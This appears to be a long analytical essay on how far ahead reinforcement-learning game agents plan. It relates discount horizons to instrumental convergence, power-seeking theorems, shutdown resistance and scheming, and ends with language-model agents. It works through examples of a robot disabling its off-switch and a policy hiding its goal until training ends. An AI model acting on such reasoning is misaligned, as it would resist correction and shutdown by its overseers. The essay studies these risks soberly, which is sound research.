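The plans researchers have found in these networks are all short. In Sokoban, they cover about 50 steps on a board with 64 playable squares. In chess, they cover at most four of the player's own moves and three replies. Fifty decisions would cover less than seven seconds of OpenAI Five's play, although a single push in Sokoban can matter much more than a single action in Dota 2.

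The Sokoban agent's reach is also limited. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that selects actions, the agent could play on boards of any size. It solved zigzag corridors on grids of up to 15×15 squares but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how much thinking time it had. The researchers later made a 40×40 level solvable by changing the network's weights themselves, without training.

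Both networks have a separate set of numbers for each square, which makes it easy to store a plan square by square. OpenAI Five's LSTM did not have this layout. The plain LSTM that did not benefit from thinking time in the experiments by Guez and colleagues also lacked it, but that network was tiny and played Sokoban poorly, so its failure is weak evidence about larger ones. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network and in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment less suited to planning.

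## What would instrumental goal pursuit require of an agent's horizon?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, limits the thesis to sufficiently intelligent agents and argues that they will converge because the same means serve a wide range of ends. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expect an agent to try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goals are.

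The thesis does not account for time. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because they would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the delivery. Whether an instrumental goal is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would give up to pursue it, how likely the agent is to succeed and how long the benefit takes to arrive.

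### How long an agent can wait for a benefit

Suppose an act costs c now and brings a benefit b after n steps. For an agent that maximises discounted reward, it is worthwhile only if

γⁿ·b > c

Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the delay:

n < ln(b/c) / (−ln γ)

When γ is close to 1, the limit is almost exactly the discount horizon multiplied by ln(b/c). The table gives the longest acceptable delay for three of the horizons discussed earlier.

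| Discount horizon | Benefit twice the cost | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 seconds | 4.6 s | 15 s | 46 s | 1.5 min |
| 22 seconds | 15 s | 51 s | 2.6 min | 5.1 min |
| 14 minutes | 9.7 min | 32 min | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours |

With the 14-minute (840-second) horizon, a tenfold gain must arrive within about 32 minutes to be worth the wait, and a millionfold gain within about 3.2 hours. Each further factor of ten extends the limit by only 32 minutes, and a one-in-ten chance of success shortens it by the same amount.

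Many instrumental goals bring lasting benefits rather than a single reward. A gain of b at every step from step n onwards has a discounted value of γⁿ·b/(1 − γ), the same as a single reward at step n of b times the discount horizon in steps. With OpenAI Five's final horizon of 6,300 steps, giving up 1 unit of reward now to permanently raise the reward per step by 0.001 is worthwhile if the increase begins within about 26 minutes.

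The discount factor also affects when an agent has reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and would run forever, but its operators will switch it off 1,000 steps from now. It can disable the switch by giving up five steps of work. With γ = 0.99, this is worthwhile only if the shutdown is at most about 300 steps away, so the robot has no reason to do it yet. If it can still reach the switch 700 steps later, it loses nothing by waiting and will disable the switch then. If this is its only chance, it will keep working and let the shutdown happen. With γ = 0.9999, the limit is about 76,000 steps. A short horizon therefore does much more to prevent early preparation than last-minute resistance.

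Without discounting, a benefit larger than its cost is worth any delay, as long as it arrives before the episode ends. If the agent also discounts, both the discount and the end of the episode limit how long a delay can be worthwhile. At the start of a 45-minute game with a 14-minute discount horizon, discounting is the tighter limit for benefits up to about 25 times the cost, and the end of the game is for larger ones.

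For a model-free policy, the inequality describes which actions training can favour because of the delayed benefit alone. The policy can still learn the same actions from an earlier reward, as in the bridge example.

### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the convergence thesis into theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate the power of a position s, they take many possible reward functions, find the best discounted return the agent could get from s under each, subtract the reward for being in s now, and average the results:

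POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best possible return from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step, so power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

One of their examples is a small graph in which an agent at a junction can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and cannot reverse its choice. Each room has an entrance and two inner positions. In the right room, the agent can stay at either inner position or move between them. In the left room, it can stay at only one, and must return there the step after visiting the other. Every position, including shutdown, has its own reward, which the agent receives at each step it spends there.

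If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½, the average of one such number. An inner position in the right room has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers. In the left room, the position where the agent can stay has a power of (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ). The table also gives the chance that each choice at the junction is best under the same random rewards.

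| Choice | Power, γ near 0 | Power, γ near 1 | Chance of being best, γ = 0 | Chance of being best, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 24% |
| Left room | 0.67 | 0.58 | 33% | 29% |
| Right room | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% | 47% |

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The shutdown state and the two entrances are equally likely to offer the highest reward, so the agent tends to avoid shutdown only because it has two alternatives. Near γ = 1, the agent's choice depends on where it can stay in the long run, and the right room offers the most possibilities. The left room loses power as γ rises because the agent can visit the room's second position only every other step, which makes no difference to an agent that looks one step ahead.

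The theorems do not require rewards to be random. If a reward function makes the left room better than the right, swapping the rewards of each position on the left with those of its counterpart on the right makes the right room better, because it now offers everything the left room did before, and more. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so for any given set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing them among the positions favour right as favour left.

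This result holds for every γ, but it requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another, a condition Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. They also prove a more widely applicable result: for any given state, the best policy under most reward functions does not end up staying there for ever. Since an agent that has shut down can't leave that state, the best policy under most reward functions avoids shutdown. They prove this only for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

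They show that an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly below 1. They do not show that it is still the best action for most reward functions, or how close γ must be to 1. By the delay inequality, how close γ must be should depend on how much immediate reward the agent gives up and how many steps pass before it can use its extra options.

Gaining power can even be a detour. In another of their examples, one path keeps three final states within reach and has a power of ¾, while a second path leads to only two of them and has a power of ⅔. The second path is still best for two-thirds of random reward functions, because it reaches those two states sooner. The agent needs the first path only if the third state is the best.

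Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems do not establish this, since the environments they cover contain no other agents with interests of their own. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and acts optimally, and the researchers caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

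### What changes for trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can change its choice. Suppose that for every goal that leads it to shut down, swapping rewards between states produces three distinct goals that lead it to stay on. Then at least three times as many goals lead it to stay on as to shut down, even if it chooses badly in other ways.

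Counting these exchanges also strengthens the earlier result. In the two-room graph with γ = 1, at least three-quarters of the ways of distributing any set of rewards favour avoiding shutdown, up from at least half. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of others within reach. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would favour dying immediately.

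In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, because training does not select goals at random from all possible reward functions. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit its behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

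Suppose this kind of agent enters a new situation where it can shut down and can no longer reach any state it saw in training. Training did not determine the rewards that its learned goal gives to the new states. If the goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly produces another goal that fits training equally well. This second goal favours staying on if γ is high enough.

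The condition on γ is that discounted visits to the repeatable state must add up to more than one, because in this model the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. If the agent arrives k steps later than it could have shut down and then stays, the visits add up to γᵏ/(1 − γ). This is greater than one for delays of up to 458 steps when γ = 0.99 and up to 21 steps when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, the agent must arrive no later than it could have shut down.

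If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this lower bound is 90%. A higher γ lets more distant states qualify, so the fraction rises as γ approaches 1.

This is the most direct link between the discount factor and resistance to shutdown, but it depends on strong assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar list several, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that every goal that fits training is equally likely. The proof also assumes that the agent finds the best course of action for its goal in states it has never visited. A model-free policy has no procedure that guarantees this, and in a new situation it may repeat behavior that worked in training. The result applies better to an agent that plans with an accurate model and a high γ.

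### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting reward functions. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would behave terribly if those two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't make helping any less likely either. Training similarly shapes an agent's goals, so the number of bad goals is a poor guide to their probability.

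Restricting the count to goals consistent with training only partly answers this objection. Krakovna and Kramar's proof still lets the rewards of new states vary freely and counts every arrangement of those rewards equally. But an agent that learned to collect coins in thousands of levels is more likely to value coins in the next level than to value an arbitrary piece of wall.

The count also depends on how the designers divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or agents will value all of Dreamland's states about equally, so that the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. The second is far more plausible, and it weakens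 any prediction that relies on shutdown being only one state among many.

An agent that keeps its options open also need not take power from people. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many goals, but most people who could use more of it wouldn't rob a bank. An agent could likewise make modest efforts to avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity. The theorems do not show how much power an agent will seek or what it will sacrifice to get it.

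Gallow tests the thesis by assuming that an agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would protect its life or bring it resources. With more acts or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and argues that the three biases give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

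The result for single choices is less damaging than it looks, because instrumental goals matter for the choices they make possible later. Gallow's third bias, towards more choices later, is closer to what Turner and colleagues call power. Gallow replies that having more choices is not power in any ordinary sense. He adds that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is trivially useful, in the same way that free birthday candles are.

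Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney defines one position as giving more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative offers and more. If the advantage extends in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful position and will accept at least a small risk to get it. This willingness to take a risk is the best answer to the birthday-candle objection, because it means agents will give something up for power.

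Tarsney also shows where this argument fails. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. The first option is better for an agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible, but the second is better for an agent that values only one outcome, because it gives a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. So neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts which one an agent with unknown goals will choose.

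Most real choices involve such trade-offs, so instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, which would let it achieve almost any goal. Tarsney also notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the theorems establish only weak tendencies, but not to Thorstad's point that trained goals are not random.

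Unlike the theorems by Turner and colleagues, Tarsney's results involve no discounting. The agent's preferences depend only on the final outcome, so a delay matters only if it changes that outcome. This setup resembles that of a game agent with γ = 1 and a reward only for the result. For an agent that discounts, a more powerful position also has to lead to reward soon enough.

### Gathering information under different discount factors

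Information is a convergent instrumental goal on Tarsney's account, because an agent that receives it for free can always ignore it. Real information usually costs something and delays the reward. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, measured how much of it planning agents gathered under different discount factors. The agents knew the rules of each task and searched a few steps ahead, and each episode ended when they made their final choice:

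- In Tiger, the agent must choose between two options, one of which is dangerous. A correct choice earns 10 and a wrong one loses 100. Listening first costs 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time.
- In Diagnosis, it must identify one of four conditions. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50. It can use two tests, each of which costs 1 and is 80% accurate.
- In Bandit, one of four arms pays 10 and the others pay 1. Inspecting an arm costs 0.5 and is 80% accurate.

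One agent's only objective was reward, so it gathered information only as a means to that end. The other also received a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. The table gives the average number of observations per episode, with the share of correct final choices in brackets.

| γ | Tiger, reward only | Diagnosis, reward only | Bandit, reward only | Diagnosis, with bonus | Bandit, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
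| 0.9 | 2.8 (99%) | 5.9 (88%) | 2.1 (64%) | 5.8 (86%) | 2.1 (59%) |
| 0.95 | 4.2 (100%) | 6.0 (88%) | 2.1 (63%) | 6.1 (89%) | 2.1 (60%) |
| 0.99 | 4.1 (100%) | 5.8 (90%) | 2.4 (64%) | 9.9 (97%) | 5.0 (86%) |
| 1 | 4.1 (100%) | 5.8 (90%) | 3.5 (70%) | 9.7 (97%) | 5.2 (86%) |

Cooper and Velasquez conclude that discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 made both agents effectively near-sighted in Diagnosis and Bandit. The agent with the bonus observed far more once γ reached 0.99, but it valued information partly for its own sake. The reward-only agent is therefore the better test of an instrumental goal, and its behaviour changed much less. It inspected more arms in Bandit when γ rose to 1 and listened more in Tiger when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, but in Diagnosis the discount factor made almost no difference.

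They attribute the near-sightedness to a horizon shorter than the number of observations the agents needed. But γ = 0.9 gives a discount horizon of ten steps, and the agents made only about two observations in Bandit. The value lost by waiting is a more likely explanation. With γ = 0.9, postponing a reward of 10 by one step reduces its value by 1, which is twice the penalty for inspecting an arm. With γ = 0.99, the reduction is only 0.1.

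Shallow search may explain why the reward-only agent gained so little from a higher γ. In the main experiments, the search covered three steps in Diagnosis and two in Bandit, too few to capture the value of a longer series of observations. The bonus gave the other agent a reason to observe at every step.

### What an agent needs

To pursue an instrumental goal because of its distant payoff, an agent needs:

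- **A horizon that covers the payoff.** The benefit must arrive before the episode ends, and soon enough after the agent's last chance to act that discounting leaves it larger than the cost. During training, it must also be large enough to stand out from errors in the value estimates.
- **A state and action space that contains the means.** An agent that can only move through a simulated maze cannot disable a switch in the room where the computer stands. Nor can it make a plan about the switch if its observations and its model represent nothing outside the maze.
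- **Experience of the link between the means and the payoff, or a model from which to infer it.** A model-free agent needs training in which such acts, or similar ones, often led to the benefit. A planning agent can do without that experience if its model covers the link, as with the last planks of the bridge.

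## Could these game agents have represented long-range instrumental plans?

A sceptic can argue that none of the four agents could have planned, for example, to avoid being switched off. The argument has three premises:

1. Benefits that arrive after the training horizon leave no mark on the policy.
2. A model-free policy cannot put together a plan that it has never practised.
3. The game contains no means to goals outside it.

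The premises apply differently to plans within the game, such as saving gold for a fight ten minutes later, and to plans that extend beyond it, such as preventing a shutdown to win more games.

### Benefits that arrive too late

In the section *Two concepts of an "episode"* of his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the stretch of time over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. It can differ from the unit that designers call an episode. For AlphaStar, which had no discount on winning, it lasted until the end of the match, as it did for AlphaZero and for MuZero in board games. For OpenAI Five, the discount factor weakened the pressure to consider consequences well before the end of a long match.

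Training did not reward any of these agents for what happened after a game, so the first premise is right about direct pressure. But training can produce a goal that extends beyond the period it rewards. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. The goals "collect coins for ten minutes" and "collect coins for ever" may earn the same reward, so training could produce either.

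Carlsmith suggests that an unlimited goal may even be more natural, because goals do not come with time limits by default. But training penalises such a goal whenever pursuing it lowers immediate reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might instead write a letter urging the world to solve it within a century, which would earn it less reward.

Game agents could never give up points in one match to gain points in a later one, because the game reset after every match. An agent with a goal covering all future matches would therefore have played exactly like one with a goal limited to the current match, and training could not have favored either.

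Training sometimes accidentally creates incentives that span episodes. Carlsmith describes a test by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If the previous agent gave points, today's agent earns 11 by taking the point or 10 by giving. Otherwise, it earns 1 or 0. Taking the point always earns one point more that day, and simple policy-gradient agents learned to take it.

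Some agents that learned a value for each action became generous instead. An agent that keeps giving also keeps receiving 10 points, and those points raise its estimate of the value of giving. With certain settings, these agents gave almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm did not count rewards from later days.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned their policies through gradient updates, as did the agents that stayed selfish. Selection among whole agents can still add pressure to plan further ahead. In a deliberately unrealistic example, Carlsmith imagines 1,000 StarCraft agents that each play 100 games, with the designers keeping the agent that does best in the last game. This would favour an agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the final one. He expects such selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases.

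Self-play links one game to the next, because how an agent plays affects its training and therefore its future opponents. Training might select for a habit through this link. To plan around the link deliberately, an agent would have needed knowledge of the training process, which its observations did not contain.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* draws a distinction that gives the second premise some support. A direct optimiser works out the best action when a situation arises, as tree search does. An amortised optimiser learns in advance to map situations to good actions. Amos (2022) explains in a tutorial that amortised optimisation uses what similar problems have in common to predict their solutions. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many later uses, hence the name "amortised".

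In simplified form, a direct optimiser solves this problem afresh in every situation s:

a = the action with the highest predicted return U(s, a)

An amortised optimiser instead solves one large problem during training:

θ = the parameters that minimise Σ_i loss(f_θ(s_i), a_i)

Here s_i is a training situation, a_i is a good action in it, and f_θ is the network. After training, the agent only computes f_θ(s). Model-free reinforcement learning has no list of good actions, so it uses value estimates or policy gradients instead.

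On this account, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were amortised optimisers, while AlphaZero and MuZero used an amortised policy and value function to guide a direct search. Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can depart from its past behaviour without limit, whereas an amortised optimiser depends on how well its network generalises. More computation helps an amortised optimiser fit its training examples better, but does not give it solutions unlike any of them.

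This contrast is overstated for MuZero, whose learned model and value function become unreliable when the search considers actions that the agent rarely takes. The contrast fits AlphaZero better because the rules of chess remain accurate in strange positions, but AlphaZero's value function can still be inaccurate there.

The contrast may also be too sharp for model-free agents. Millidge noted that the best way to learn some mappings may be to build a direct optimiser inside the network, but he thought this would be difficult for networks that run a fixed number of steps and cannot loop or branch. The Sokoban agent's network loops, and researchers found that it builds and corrects routes internally. Leela's chess network represents moves several turns ahead even though it has no loops. OpenAI Five's LSTM passed information from each step to the next, so it could in principle have spread a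 longer computation over many steps.

Commenting on Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", Max H objects that amortisation is only one tool for steering towards outcomes. He points out that MuZero behaves much like a direct optimiser, although most of its parts are learned networks. The labels "direct" and "amortised" describe how designers built and trained an agent, not what its network computes.

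Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take a similar view in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They define planning towards an internally represented goal as consistently choosing behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured outcome. A single model-free network could do this if its weights and activations represented outcomes, predictions and plans. As evidence that such representations can arise, they cite agents in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product of model-free training. They say that to what extent existing model-free policies plan in this way is an open question.

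So the second premise is false as a general rule, but it may still be true of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. A network that can assemble a new route in Sokoban shows only that such learning is possible.

### What a flexible agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) further weakens the second premise, at least for agents that can pursue many different goals. It proves that an observer can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from how the agent acts under different goals.

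The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent observes the full state, the rules never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out ten repair steps in order or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

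Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. Someone tells the agent to press it 100 times and to commit in advance to the door opening either more than k times or at most k times. A competent agent commits to "more" when k is 50 and to "at most" when k is 90. It switches at around 70, which reveals the probability. With only ten presses, the switching point would give a much rougher estimate.

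The proof uses either-or goals of this general kind. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

error ≤ √( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Depth of goals | As good as possible (δ = 0) | Half as successful (δ = 0.5) | A tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
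|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The limit on the model's error shrinks with the square root of goal depth, so goals about a hundred times as deep make it ten times smaller. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it meets this standard on deep enough goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is near-sighted, meaning it only has to reach its goal on the next step, its choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and it can know that one button works more often than another without knowing much about how often either one works.

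They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents trained on more experience, they managed deeper goals, and the recovered model became more accurate at about the predicted rate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

None of the four game agents meets the theorem's conditions. They did not accept arbitrary goals, although AlphaStar's target strategies were a small step in that direction. Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide information, and in chess a captured pawn never returns, so many earlier positions cannot be reached again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden information, but it also concerns general agents. The exemption for near-sighted agents does not cover OpenAI Five or AlphaStar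 either, because their training rewarded results thousands or hundreds of steps away.

The theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. Nor does it imply that the agent knows much about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001 and goals of depth 101, the limit on the error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while behaving as if the event never happened. If a game had some obscure way to affect the outside world, it would probably be an event of this sort.

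### Means that the game leaves out

OpenAI Five could do little besides move, attack and cast spells. Its observations described heroes, buildings and terrain, but not the computers that ran it or the people who could stop it. It therefore had no way to plan against a shutdown.

Search doesn't remove this limit. AlphaZero's simulator contains only board positions and legal moves, so searching a thousand times longer would only examine more chess positions. MuZero learned its own model, but only from games. The third premise therefore applies to planners as much as to model-free policies.

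These agents lacked the kind of knowledge that Ngo and colleagues call "situational awareness". A policy with high situational awareness can choose actions using facts about itself, such as that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware and that people will react to its behaviour. Ngo and colleagues expect language models to acquire such facts from internet text. The game agents' training data, including the human matches that AlphaStar imitated, contained nothing comparable.

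An exception to the premise is that a game can contain means its designers did not know about. Ngo and colleagues note that some agents have earned reward by exploiting bugs in their training environments. This is more likely in a large program such as Dota 2 than in the rules of Go. But a bug that raises the score is still a means to reward within the game. To serve a goal outside the game, the bug would have to give the agent access to something else on the computer, and the agent would have to find a use for that access.

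This premise is about how an agent is connected to the world, so it is no reassurance about the same training method in another setting. Connecting OpenAI Five's outputs to a real switch would make the premise false, but the network would still have no experience linking the switch to anything it had learned to value.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that the agents "could not have held" long-range plans can mean that the network could not encode one, that training did not favour learning one, or that the agents had no opportunity to show one in the game. For both kinds of plan, the table lists each claim as "supported" (the evidence favours it), "contradicted" (the evidence counts against it) or "open" (the evidence does neither).

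| Agent and plan | Unable to encode it | No reason to learn it | No occasion to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, within a match | Open | Contradicted for delays of several minutes | Contradicted, but shaped rewards and scripts hide the cause |
| AlphaStar, within a match | Open | Contradicted for the whole match | Contradicted, but human examples hide the cause |
| AlphaZero, within a game | Contradicted as far as its search reaches; open beyond that | Contradicted for the whole game | Contradicted |
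| MuZero, within a game | Contradicted as far as its search reaches; open beyond that | Contradicted for whole board games; supported for long delays in Atari | Contradicted |
| OpenAI Five, beyond the game | Open | Supported | Supported |
| AlphaStar, beyond the game | Open | Supported | Supported |
| AlphaZero, beyond the game | Supported for its search; open for its network | Supported | Supported |
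| MuZero, beyond the game | Very likely for its search; open for its network | Supported | Supported |

In the lower half of the table, "open" means that a network with millions of parameters might have the capacity to encode a plan about the outside world, given suitable training. That capacity is no reason to suspect that OpenAI Five contained such a plan, because it had no information to build one from and no pressure to do so.

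The sceptic is therefore right about plans beyond the game, but chiefly because of what the agents could observe, do and gain. This does not show that their networks were too simple to plan. The argument fails for plans within the game, because training rewarded benefits minutes away, and both Dota 2 and StarCraft II offer plenty of opportunities to prepare for them. The three premises do not settle whether the networks of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar represented such plans or only learned actions that happened to serve them.

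### Do dangerous goals need long horizons?

Several writers treat a long horizon as a condition for the most dangerous behaviour. Ngo and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but add that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until the coffee arrives. They worry more about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations.

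They illustrate the difference with a policy whose goal conflicts with the reward function. If it looks only one step ahead, it takes the action that best serves its own goal, which reveals the conflict, and training changes the policy. If it looks far enough ahead and knows that it is in training, it can hide the conflict by taking the rewarded action until training ends, and so keep its goal.

Ngo and colleagues expect broad goals to arise mainly through generalisation. Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, which also learned to follow them in French. This is evidence of generalisation, but going from a ten-minute goal to a ten-year one is a much bigger step. An agent trained from scratch on a single game has even less to generalise from than a language model does.

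Some behaviour that looks like power-seeking doesn't need a long horizon. In a toy game that Ngo and colleagues describe, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When testers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough for every box. It seems to have learned to value keys for their own sake. OpenAI Five could have learned to value gold in a similar way, since gaining gold directly earned it reward.

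Carlsmith considers goals that extend beyond the episode essential to scheming, his term for faking good behaviour in training to gain power later. He thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because training on month-long tasks accustoms a model to reasoning about distant consequences. But he calls part of this intuition hazy, and points out that a month is still far shorter than a trillion years. Feedback on short episodes can also teach long-term goals if the people giving it reward actions they expect to help later, such as decisions that should raise a company's profit next year. The designers of OpenAI Five did something similar on a smaller scale when they rewarded the agents for taking towers and collecting gold.

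In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that long horizons would give AI much of an advantage. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, because by "long-term" they mean goals on the scale of running a country or taking over the world. By that standard, all four game agents had only short-term goals.

They argue mainly that the real world is chaotic. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps less with strategy than with engineering. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI, and see no decisive advantage for the all-AI company. Chess is a poor guide because AlphaZero could try a move in its simulator, see the result and undo it, which nobody can do in the real world.

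Barak and Edelman also use Swedish army test scores as evidence. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. One reply to *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* explains that this is weak evidence because also selecting for other qualities would lower the leaders' average score, even if intelligence makes every leader better.

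In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy raises a more fundamental objection. She argues that chaos wipes out the effects of early advantages in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, but wealth and technology can keep growing. An agent doesn't have to predict the weather in ten years to benefit from having more resources then. The essay's reply is that simple rules capture most of the predictable part of such growth, so sophisticated planners gain little. That may be true of forecasting, but it doesn't show that acquiring resources early brings no advantage. "Gather resources" is itself a simple rule that an agent could follow without an elaborate strategy.

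They also argue that if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward during training falls exponentially. With a 1% risk per step, only about 0.004% of attempts survive 1,000 steps. Dota 2 is an exception, because in self-play one side wins however badly both play. An OpenAI agent rewarded only for winning and losing still learned to beat a hand-written program in games of about 20,000 steps. But real projects can end without a winner.

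Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that long-term goals will not reliably emerge unless they correlate with those objectives. They concede that such goals could emerge by accident, but expect this to be easier to prevent than misalignment in an AI built to care about the long term. A commenter replies that many long-term goals, but few short-term ones, would lead a capable model to perform well in training to protect its goal from change. This argument assumes that the model understands its own training, so it doesn't apply to the game agents.

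Nate Soares connects horizons and goals even more closely. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, he argues that an AI able to complete long, difficult projects will also "want" things, meaning that it keeps steering towards a target despite obstacles. Paul Christiano disagrees in the replies. A system that can work out which actions would achieve one goal may do the same for another goal on request, without having a fixed want of its own. Another reply suggests training an AI for a six-month project by having people rate each hour of its work. Such an AI might care only about the next rating.

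By Soares's definition, AlphaZero wants to win at chess, because it adjusts to every move its opponent makes, but it has no wants about anything off the board. How persistently an agent pursues a goal is separate from how wide a range of things the goal concerns, and the game agents pursued narrow goals persistently.

### Language-model agents

The reasoning about training horizons also applies to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the other two premises offer much less reassurance about them. In a 2025 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the researcher David Lindner describes a training method that limits the horizon. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of its long-term effects, so an agent gains nothing in training from tampering with its reward signal now to score more later. Lindner adds that the agent can still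 seek approval by bad means within a single step. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* warns of another drawback of short horizons, which is that a model that cares only about results people can check soon may be hard to use on questions that resolve much later. The game's own limits no longer apply when an agent can write code, use the internet and talk to people, and when its training text describes computers, companies and AI training. Such an agent may be able to combine facts it has read into a plan it has never practised. It also accepts a wide range of goals in words, which makes it more like the agents in the theorem by Richens and colleagues. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites that theorem in arguing that general agents need a model of their environment, but observes that research on language-model agents has focused almost exclusively on policies. Researchers therefore need to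 measure how far ahead these agents look directly, rather than infer it from the horizons of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar.
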